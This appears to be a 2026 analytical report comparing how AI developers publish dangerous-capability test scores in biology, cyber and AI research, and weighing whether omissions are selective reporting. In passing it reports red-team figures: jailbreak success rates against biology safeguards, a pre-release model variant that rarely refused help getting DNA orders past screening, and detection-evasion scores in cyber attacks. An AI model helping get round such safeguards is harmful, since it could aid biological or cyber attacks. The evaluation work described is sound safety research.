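The Future of Life Institute's November list is detailed enough to repeat the count for the previous generation. It covers bio and chemical risk, cyber, AI research and scheming. For each developer, it describes the tests and the threshold and gives the pages of the card where they appear.

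| Developer | 2025 model | Public tests with a score | 2026 model | Public tests with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | Mythos 5.1 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 4 | Grok 4.6 | 5 |

(Anthropic's four assumes that its LAB-Bench subset still included ProtocolQA, as it had for Opus 4.)

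Only eleven of the sixteen tests existed for most of 2025. Counting only the tests available at the time, developers filled about 30% of the possible cells in both years. Four developers reported VCT and three reported ProtocolQA in both years. AI research had three scores each year, and no two developers reported the same test.

Those totals are stable, but the developers reporting the tests have changed. In 2025, Meta was the only developer without a VCT score, and in 2026 it is Google. Anthropic and Google no longer report ProtocolQA, while Meta and xAI now do.

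The lists and the table also give different pictures of Anthropic. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages on frontier risks in the Opus 4 card, against 16 for o3, 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 for Llama 4, and found no card for Grok 3. Anthropic was far ahead by that measure. It is fourth in the table because the table counts only public tests, and most of those 36 pages covered tests that outsiders cannot run. Both measures are useful, since the page count shows how much a company tells its readers and the table shows how much of that they can check against other companies' models.

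### What other surveys counted

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight developers. They gave a developer credit for a model if its model card had at least a line or two on methods and results. They found no published biology tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Among the other four, Anthropic reported ten tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for o3.

The three public tests they found most often were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. These are still the three most reported biology tests in the table, if ProtocolQA is counted as LAB-Bench. Of the three, only VCT was not yet largely saturated, which is consistent with four of the five cards still reporting it.

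Two earlier findings no longer hold. xAI now reports three of the four biology tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google's biology tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. These are the easiest kind of test to report, yet Google is the only one of the three with no public biology score in the table.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, from October 2025, looked at fewer cards in much more depth, comparing the reports on o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM's 23 criteria. For most tests, two analysts separately checked the reports against each criterion. They then settled disagreements as a group and invited the companies to object. Between them, the three reports met 16 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. No report met the other seven. All three lacked an example question, a full account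 of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what result would have changed the conclusion.

STREAM covers much more than whether a developer altered a test. An entry marked R could fail most of STREAM's other criteria, so the table makes reporting look better than it is.

The last missing item matters most for linking scores to verdicts. In spring 2025, OpenAI described its models as close to giving novices real help with biological threats. o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain what would have put it over the risk threshold. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests but did not make clear which ones its decision depended on. Both companies reported results, but readers could not tell how those results led to the conclusions. OpenAI's newer system cards are better in this respect because they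 give thresholds for the main biology tests.

The surveys sometimes disagree. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with human and expert baselines for the biology tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Google compared the model only with other Gemini models on its biology and chemistry benchmarks. The institute may have treated expert assessment of open-ended answers as a baseline. Such choices affect ratings of detail more than they affect lists of test names, which is a reason to base counts on the names.

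By September 2026, the amount of text had become a problem in itself. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, along with launch pages and evaluation reports, and counted about 476,000 words. They put the average system card at 30,700 words, which fits the total only if the average excludes the shorter model cards. They concluded that two releases can each have long results tables and still share "relatively little clean, head-to-head evidence". They didn't count the shared tests, but the 15 matches out of 160 for dangerous capabilities support their conclusion in that area.

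A much larger survey suggests that the problem extends well beyond dangerous-capability tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, the result came from a single party, so there was nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. The survey also looked for the settings needed to repeat a run. Where a developer and an outsider had both published a result, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of those settings and the developers none.

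## What outside testers measured where developers published nothing

Outside testers have measured at least nine of the scores missing from the developers' cards. Seven are for Google models, and none is for a cyber test. Most look ordinary beside rivals' scores from the same period, but the one VCT score is far above the levels at which OpenAI and Anthropic become concerned.

Meta produced four of these scores when it ran Gemini 3.1 Pro as a comparison for Muse Spark. METR measured four time horizons. The last score comes from TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks*, which lists a result for an agent that Fractal AI Research built around Gemini 3 Pro.

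| Model | Test | Outside score | Tester | Rivals at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | VCT | 46.9% | Meta | Muse Spark 49.7%, GPT-5.5 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ProtocolQA | 89.9% | Meta | Muse Spark 87.3%, GPT-5.4 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | WMDP (biology, chemistry) | 90.1%, 85.6% | Meta | Muse Spark 88.4%, 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MLE-bench, 30 competitions | 40.7% | Meta | Claude Opus 4.6 52.0%, GPT-5.4 18.6% |
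| Gemini 3 Pro | MLE-bench | 61% | Fractal AI Research | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | METR's time horizon | About 40 minutes | METR | o3 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | METR's time horizon | 1 hour 50 minutes | METR | o3 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | METR's time horizon | 3 hours 57 minutes | METR | GPT-5 3 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | METR's time horizon | About a work week | METR | |

The table does not draw on Epoch AI's benchmark database, the benchmarks' own leaderboards or the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Those sources may have scores that are missing here.

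### Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology

The VCT score is the most important of the nine because Google had reported the test for two earlier models and then left it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9%, slightly below Muse Spark but well above OpenAI's threshold of 31% and more than double Anthropic's, which is the experts' average.

SecureBio's results agree with this. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have scored lower in its tests too. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outperform every human expert who took the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. A model can outperform every expert without having the highest overall score, because experts often answer only some of the questions and SecureBio ranks the model against each expert separately.

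So the score Google left out would have stood out against human scores, though not against those of rival models. Google could have published it and still defended its verdict, because it had already said that high scores on such tests are not enough to show that a model is dangerous.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well on practical laboratory tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on writing code for a laboratory robot. Google's model was again among the leading models but not clearly ahead of the others.

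ProtocolQA and WMDP add little information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a few points higher than Muse Spark on ProtocolQA and about the same on WMDP, which is nearly saturated. Meta's figures for a rival's model warrant some suspicion, but less here because Meta published two comparisons in which its own model came second.

### AI research and time horizons

The two MLE-bench scores show how much a result depends on the software around the model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 61% inside Fractal's agent, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.7% in Meta's setup. Meta's smaller set of competitions may explain part of the gap. Only the higher score passes Meta's 60% reference point. Google could have honestly reported either kind of result, but readers would have drawn different conclusions from each.

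METR's time horizon is easier to compare across models because one organisation measures every model. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Developers don't set their thresholds in hours, so a model's horizon can only be compared with those of rival models.

By that yardstick, the missing scores point in different directions:

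- **Gemini 2.5 Pro** had a horizon less than half as long as o3's. Publishing it would have hurt Google commercially and reassured people worried about autonomous AI.
- **Grok 4** had the longest horizon METR had measured until GPT-5. METR had published the figure by the time GPT-5 came out in early August 2025, and xAI's card is dated 20 August, so xAI could have quoted it.
- **Gemini 3 Pro** was slightly ahead of GPT-5 when METR measured both with a later version of its tasks.

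Grok 4 is the clearest case of an omission that mattered for safety. It was at the frontier in a skill xAI wasn't testing for, and readers of its model card had no way to know.

The estimates are rough. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so a rise in the horizon within that range means little. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. All the horizons in the table are above 30 minutes, so comparisons between them are more meaningful.

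METR's measurements of very long time horizons are uncertain. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take them. The margins of error were "still very wide".

METR updated its results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The table's figure for Astra comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to a report in The Information. The figure is too imprecise to rank Astra against other recent models. But if it is even roughly right, Astra can do far longer tasks than the 2025 models, and OpenAI's main AI research results for Astra don't show this in a form people can compare across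 companies.

### Three VCT scores for one model

Outside scores are also useful when the developer published its own. For Astra, OpenAI reports 55.78% on VCT, or 63.11% after adjusting for refusals, and quotes SecureBio's score of 57.8%. All three can be right because each reflects a different way of counting refused questions.

OpenAI's two figures imply that, of the 322 questions, Astra answered about 180 correctly, got about 118 wrong and refused about 24.

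| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 180 ÷ 322 | 56% |
| Counted as correct | (180 + 24) ÷ 322 | 63% |
| Excluded | 180 ÷ (322 − 24) | 60% |

SecureBio uses the third method, so its 57.8% should be compared with 60%. Several differences could explain the remaining gap of more than two points. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, and the two organisations may have used different prompts or numbers of attempts.

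SecureBio and OpenAI may also define refusals differently. A model trained for safety often gives a vague or partial answer instead of saying no. If SecureBio had classed about 3.5% of the answers as refusals, half of OpenAI's rate, the same number of correct answers would produce its 57.8%. I think this is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without SecureBio's refusal count.

The disagreement doesn't affect OpenAI's decision, since all the figures are far above its threshold. The two organisations' scores were also close for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with SecureBio finding about 54% and OpenAI reporting 55.5%. These checks are reassuring about OpenAI's VCT scores, but they don't cover tests that only OpenAI can run.

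The VCT scores that xAI reported in July and August 2026, 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6, lack the same support. According to OpenAI's September card, Astra's 57.8% was the highest VCT score SecureBio had seen. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) still showed no model near 67%, and the top two, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored around 60%.

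Either SecureBio had not tested these Grok models, or it scored them clearly lower than xAI did. Neither would necessarily mean xAI did anything wrong, since different tools or scoring methods could explain lower scores. But Grok's lead on VCT, which looked like one of the firmer results in the five-developer table, currently depends on xAI's own runs.

### SecureBio's results that did not rise

Astra did not improve on every biology test. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers work with especially dangerous viruses, it scored 65.9%, compared with 66.5% for Sol. On World-Class Biology, which tests knowledge only a handful of specialists have, it scored 61.6%, down from 67.6%. The table omits both tests because SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes them as non-public, although OpenAI published these results in its card.

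The first difference is too small to mean anything. The second is larger, but World-Class Biology has only 96 questions, so six points is about six questions. SecureBio's scores on this test can also shift between reports. In April, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2%. Its later report on Sol put Sol's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. Changes to the model or the test setup therefore seem able to move a score by as much as Astra's score fell.

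However, GPT-6.2 Astra scored even lower on World-Class Biology, and its score on SecureBio's molecular biology test also fell. Two falls in a row are harder to explain by chance. OpenAI's newer models may be getting better at practical virology without gaining much rare knowledge, or safety training may be affecting some answers that SecureBio doesn't count as refusals.

Excluding refusals can badly distort scores when a model refuses many questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, so its high score reflects only the few it answered. GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio marks such results on its charts, but a reader who saw only the score could conclude that a later model that answered more questions had less knowledge.

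Astra mostly did better than Sol on tasks that require the model to act. On six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI tools from research papers, Astra reached 83% of published performance and Sol reached 69%. The versions of the two models without refusal training scored almost the same, 0.728 and 0.726, on designing DNA orders that get past suppliers' safety checks.

### Who gives access and who controls publication

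Outside testers depend on developers to different degrees. SecureBio, which has the clearest published rules, asks some companies to cover the cost of testing, takes no money from others, and says it discloses which arrangement applies. Payment never depends on the results. Companies see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings".

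This rule is strong on paper, but it doesn't require companies to give SecureBio early access. SecureBio also withholds information that could help someone make a weapon. It can test models already on sale without early access. Its public dashboard covers nine companies' models and uses the same testing method for each, which makes it a better basis for comparison than the companies' cards.

METR also measures time horizons for models that are already public, so a developer can't prevent a measurement by leaving it out of a card. But METR's capacity is limited, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model late or skip it entirely. A missing time horizon is therefore weak evidence about the developer.

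In cybersecurity, the outside results examined here come from private tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no planted way in, which both Astra models solved. The institute, part of a government department, tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do.

The security firm Irregular, working under contract, also used its own tests to evaluate Astra. Astra's average success rate on long attacks was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, but the two models scored nearly the same on avoiding detection, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Readers can learn more about a real attack from these results than from most public benchmarks. But the results don't fill any cells in the table, and both sets cover only OpenAI's models, so they can't show how Google's or xAI's models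 compare.

### What outsiders miss

Testers without special access usually get the public model with its safeguards on. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may prevent testers from doing enough runs to get a reliable score. Meta had no biology scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because of refusals. A low score from an outside tester may therefore reflect good safeguards rather than low ability.

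Early access solves some of this, but it is often short. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had about two and a half weeks between getting access and delivering its final report. It found that one early version, with the separate filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting DNA orders past safety checks. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. A tester using the public product would have missed the weakness, because the filters blocked every request.

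Outside testers also choose which models and tests to cover, and public trackers go out of date. In April 2026, TakeoverBench still listed 55% as the best Cybench score, two months after Anthropic had reported 93% on a slightly reduced version of the test. TakeoverBench is more useful for older VCT scores. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only on the easier single-choice form of VCT, but TakeoverBench lists 38% for the model, compared with 44% for o3. The 38% probably comes from SecureBio's runs of the standard test, because TakeoverBench's figures for o3 and o1 match those runs.

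Outside testers have made broad comparisons, at least in biology. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers 27 models from all the major AI companies on eight tests, including WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and the VCT questions without images. But such comparisons need regular updates, and old questions lose their value. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks, which are also thought to be the most relevant to real risks. For some of the missing scores, results on the hardest questions would therefore be more informative than the overall percentage.

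Other large testing projects measure something else. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of six models on its own office tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on 78 models, but most of its 17 private benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold up and how agents behave. Gray Swan also worked with OpenAI, one of the companies it rates, on the security tests in the Astra card, so it is not fully independent of OpenAI.

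Its tracker still has some safety evidence on Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, the two models missing from Google's index of model cards. For Neon, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 6.2% chance of breaking the safeguards, compared with 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't show how useful either model's help would be to an attacker, which the missing VCT score would help measure.

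## Do the omissions look like selective reporting?

Most of the omissions don't look like selective reporting, but two sets are suspicious. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card leaves out biology scores that were probably high enough to worry other developers, and xAI stopped reporting two tests on which Grok had done poorly. An omission alone can't prove selective reporting, because a reader would also need to know the missing score and, preferably, when the developer decided to leave it out.

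### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Which scores go missing | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding danger | The alarming ones, above a threshold or far above the last model's | Outside testers later find high scores |
| Advertising | The weak ones, below a rival's or the last model's | Strong scores reach the launch page, especially in cyber |
| Saturation | The near-perfect ones | Developers drop a test at about the same time and adopt harder ones |
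| House practice, cost or hazard | Any, regardless of how they came out | The same tests are missing for one model after another |

"Hazard" means the risk that a published result helps an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which set out the STREAM checklist, accepts hazard as a reason to withhold details. It recommends that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Hazard is a good reason to withhold an example question about a virus, but a weaker reason to withhold a percentage score. Even so, an attacker might use a very high score to choose which model to try.

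Developers' usual reporting habits probably account for most of the empty cells. In about 30 of the table's 80 cells, the developer has never reported the test for any model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation some indirect support. It counted safety-related terms in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face. The amount of safety documentation depended mainly on who had made the model, and a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. But term counts don't measure test scores, and a developer could run a test on every model and never publish the results.

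The explanations overlap, so they are hard to separate. A developer could omit a near-perfect score on a hacking test because the test is saturated or because the score is alarming, though it could also report the score because it is good advertising.

A developer can also hide danger without leaving a cell empty by testing only the version of a model that refuses harmful requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025) compared what companies had reported with and without safeguards. OpenAI published both kinds of result for o1. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic published capability results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only for a version that rarely refused. A low score from a model that often refuses could be marked R in the table and still mislead readers.

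### When a high score is both a warning and a selling point

It is often unclear which result a developer wants from a dangerous-capability test, whereas in a drug trial the manufacturer's preferred result is usually clear. For example, OpenAI put Astra's 100% on ExploitBench in the opening paragraph of the launch page, next to its scores in mathematics and reasoning. Further down, it used the same score, along with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, to explain why Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

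A developer with a high cyber score therefore has reasons both to publish it and to hide it. These motives could cancel out, so scores could have influenced what developers reported even if the table shows no bias.

Biology scores are probably less useful as advertising than cyber scores. Security teams will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, but few customers need one that can work out why a virus failed to grow. Google's product page for Gemini 4 fits this, since it lists scores on two of the cyber tests and none on dangerous biology. The difference is smaller for general laboratory skill, which drug researchers want and OpenAI sells in its GPT-Rosalind models. If developers report selectively, they are therefore most likely to hide results on VCT and to advertise results on the cyber tests.

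The record barely fits that expectation. Most of the tests that developers stopped reporting without saying so are biology tests, and every score that appears only on a launch page is for a cyber test. However, Google accounts for nearly all of these cases, so the pattern may be specific to that company.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer runs 24 tests on a new model. The model passes the danger threshold on 12 of them and falls short on the other 12. The developer then reports half of the tests:

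| | Reported | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the threshold | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Did not pass | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the developer had picked 12 tests to report without looking at the scores. There are 2,704,156 ways to choose 12 tests out of 24. In 48,400 of them (220 × 220), the model passed exactly three of the chosen tests, and in another 4,501 it passed two or fewer. Together these make up 1.96% of the total. Doubling that, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.04.

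By the usual 0.05 standard, this is evidence that the developer's choice of which results to report was related to the scores, and it looks like the company is hiding dangerous capabilities.

A second developer with no wish to hide anything could produce the same table and p-value as the first by retiring any test on which the model scores above 95% and any test with a faulty grader. Nine of the 12 passed tests have scores above 95%. The other three have graders that wrongly reject good answers, which is why the model scored lower on them.

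OpenAI has retired tests for both kinds of reason, including a saturated set of hacking challenges and a protein test with a design fault.

The individual scores would help to tell the two developers apart. The second developer reports exactly the three passed tests that are not saturated. If the first had hidden nine passed tests at random, the chance of keeping those same three would be 1 in 220. But a developer trying to hide danger might hide the highest scores first, and it would then omit the same nine tests as the honest developer.

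Knowing when the developer decided to retire a test would be more useful, because a developer that announces its 95% rule before testing a model can't be reacting to that model's results. It would also help to know every test the developer ran, the final score on each retired test, and what other developers decided when their models scored about the same.

### The six silent drops

Outsiders can't apply Fisher's test to the real record because they don't know how many tests each developer ran and left out. They can only compare each test that a developer stopped reporting without comment with the nearest available score.

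| Silent drop | Nearest score | Alarming? | Weak? | Near the top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, VCT | 46.9%, measured by Meta | Yes | Slightly below rivals | No |
| Google, ProtocolQA | 89.9%, measured by Meta | No agreed threshold | No | Fairly |
| Google, WMDP | 90.1% and 85.6%, measured by Meta | No agreed threshold | No | Yes, by most accounts |
| xAI, BioLP-bench | 37%, previous model | Borderline | Yes, down from 47% | No |
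| xAI, Cybench | 53%, previous model | No | Yes, a rival had 93% | No |
| OpenAI, PaperBench | Only scores from 2025, too old to be a guide | ? | ? | ? |

No single explanation fits all six omissions. Only the missing VCT score was clearly alarming. Saturation could explain the omission of WMDP and perhaps ProtocolQA, and advertising could explain xAI's two omissions.

Six cases would be too few to show selective reporting even if all the omitted scores were alarming. They come from only four cards, and a developer probably decides what to include in a card all at once, so they should count as four independent cases. If alarming and harmless scores were equally common, all four cards would omit alarming scores by chance 1 time in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

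The timing of the drops only partly supports saturation as the explanation. Anthropic stopped reporting Cybench sometime after a model scored 93%, which fits. Meta reported its 92.9% in July 2026, which also fits, since a company would normally retire a test only after seeing such a score. But xAI dropped the same test at 53%, well short of saturation. On CyberGym, Anthropic's last known score before it retired the test was 83.8%, yet Google was promoting a score of 86.2% in September. Either companies disagree about when a test is saturated, or some keep reporting a saturated test for as long as it makes their model look good.

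### The verdict on each developer

**OpenAI.** Saturation fits OpenAI's omissions best. OpenAI replaced easy cyber tests with harder ones, published near-perfect scores on two of them and rated Astra Critical, which a company trying to hide danger would be unlikely to do. Advertising has affected the launch page more than the card, since the page's opening paragraph leaves out the card's warning about the ExploitBench score. The main evidence against OpenAI is that it published no final score for CVE-Bench and gave no known reason for dropping PaperBench. OpenAI has shown that it can report changes more fully. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September, it noted the change in the card and added Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026).

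Anthropic's omissions seem to reflect a mixture of saturated tests and a preference for private tests and expert judgement. AI research is the hardest area to judge, because scores high enough to make Anthropic's older automated tasks uninformative would also be alarming, so it could have dropped them for either reason. But Anthropic disclosed the alarming part in words. It also still reports VCT scores far above its own threshold, and it adopted cyber tests that made its models look more dangerous. There is little evidence that it selected results to advertise its models. By xAI's figures, Anthropic's Mythos 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.2 points on CyberGym, so Anthropic gave up a small lead at most when it retired the test.

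The case that omissions hide danger is stronger for Google than for any other developer. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card describes the model's biological information as more useful than its predecessor's but omits the three tests that would have shown by how much. However, Google chose that description itself and could have used milder words. The same card reports a RE-Bench score above the human reference solution, and it omits the cyber score as well as the biology scores. Google had also charted biology scores for Gemini 3 Pro only three months earlier. A switch from a 25-page report to a nine-page card explains all of this better than a wish to hide biology results, though it doesn't rule that out. If the much longer Argon report includes VCT, the short format was probably the reason for the omissions.

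Google's launch pages are another matter. They promote cyber scores for models whose cards were missing, and that looks like advertising.

Meta's silence on Llama 4 fits the advertising explanation fairly well. Meta promoted the model's high place on a chatbot leaderboard, and the VCT score it published for the model a year later was 26.1%, far below the 44% that SecureBio had measured for OpenAI's o3. Meta may also have been hiding danger, because that score was above the human expert average and anyone could download the model. For the Muse models, Meta has published some of the weakest results in the table, such as 0.8% on ExploitGym, which is the clearest evidence against advertising from any developer. Meta's reporting changed between the two model families alongside new staff, a new law and a move to closed weights, so a change in house practice fits best.

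**xAI.** A wish to advertise explains xAI's omissions better than it explains any other developer's. xAI stopped reporting BioLP-bench and Cybench after poor results, and it introduced Cybench's replacement in a chart with Grok at the top. In the same card, it left out the cyber part of WMDP, on which Grok's score had fallen. But xAI has published other weak or falling scores, including those on CVE-Bench and ProtocolQA. It doesn't seem to be hiding danger in biology, where it reports the highest VCT score of the five developers. It also left Grok 4's record METR time horizon out of that model's card, though the result would have been good advertising.

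### What happened in medicine

Medical researchers have been able to prove selective reporting because trials begin with a written plan. In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), Chan and colleagues compared the plans for 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the 122 articles that followed. The comparison covered 3,736 outcomes, the things a trial measures.

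In the average trial, the articles reported half of the outcomes about benefits and 65% of those about harms with too little data for other researchers to use in a combined analysis. Statistically significant results had higher odds of being fully reported, 2.4 times as high for benefits and 4.7 times as high for harms. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had added, removed or changed at least one primary outcome, the main thing the trial was meant to measure. Of the 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied having unreported outcomes despite clear evidence that they did.

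The figure for harms is a reason not to guess the direction of a bias. Significant results on harms were more likely to be reported in full, whereas researchers who were simply hiding bad news should have been most likely to leave them out. Some of those results may have favoured the treatment, however.

A related study, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, asked trial authors why they had left out results about benefits. Common answers included lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance. Lack of space resembles the house-practice explanation for AI developers. Leaving out results because they lack statistical significance is selective reporting by definition, even if the authors saw nothing wrong with it. An AI developer could likewise drop a test because its score seemed uninteresting, without intending to mislead.

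In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They found discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

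The journals' replies resemble the defences an AI developer might offer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every outcome, although their articles included unplanned ones. Editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agreed that researchers may change their outcomes for good reasons, and counted a change as correct reporting whenever the article declared it. The table follows the same principle by separating announced retirements from silent drops.

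Switching outcomes often doesn't make the researchers' results look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies, eight of which checked whether switching favoured significant results. It did in half of the trials, although the reviewers thought this was an underestimate. The six silent drops, likewise, may not have made the developers' results look better.

### Undisclosed variants on a chatbot leaderboard

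The closest precedent in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The website also silently removed 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of removals included only 47.

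Testing many versions and reporting only the best score can inflate the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions, random error alone would on average put the best score about two standard errors above the true level.

Arena, as the organisation behind the website is now called, disputed much of this. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It estimated the advantage at only about 11 points on its rating scale after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new users voted. It promised to mark some scores as provisional and to label retired models clearly. Willison objected that Arena's first reply did not address the main problem, which was that companies could withdraw weaker versions without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues also have an interest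 in the dispute, since several work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt the site had treated its models unfairly.

Arena's point about fading doesn't apply to system cards, because a developer usually prints a score once and nobody adds new data. There is no evidence that any of the five developers has picked the best of many versions for a dangerous-capability test. McCaslin and colleagues mention the leaderboard case as a problem that might spread to safety testing. They also point to the opposite temptation, to hide worrying results, in older industries. For example, the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

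### Does any rule require a particular test?

Many countries, including the United States, now require researchers to register a clinical trial and the outcomes they will measure before it begins. AI developers have no similar duty under their own safety policies, California law or the EU's code of practice. With one partial exception, none of these specifies a test that a developer must report.

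The exception is xAI, whose framework lists WMDP among its benchmarks. METR notes that xAI's policy relied on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most. xAI left the cyber part of WMDP out of the first Grok 4.5 card, which is the closest any of the five has come to breaking a promise about a public test, although naming a benchmark is not a promise to report every part of it each time. METR's December 2025 survey also found that xAI's policy was the only one of the five that did not cover how often to test or how to bring out a model's full abilities.

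The commitments in the other policies are broader. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to publish the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for each category of risk, and Anthropic's commitment to release "key information" about its evaluations. OpenAI could meet its commitment with any reasonable test in each category, and Anthropic's is too vague to check.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The commitments were often worded so vaguely that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them.

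California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It encourages but doesn't require them to follow industry best practice. Google's biology verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which includes no score, would probably count as a summary of a result.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what they removed and why. It is unclear whether leaving out a test counts as a redaction. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is also unclear. Legislators had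 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Late cards raise a more serious legal question than missing tests. The law requires a developer to publish the summaries by the time it releases a new frontier model. Meta's report on Muse Spark and xAI's card for Grok 4.5 came out after the models launched, and Google's index still had no card for Gemini 4 Carbon weeks after the model's first release. These delays don't prove a violation, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company may publish the summaries somewhere other than a system card.

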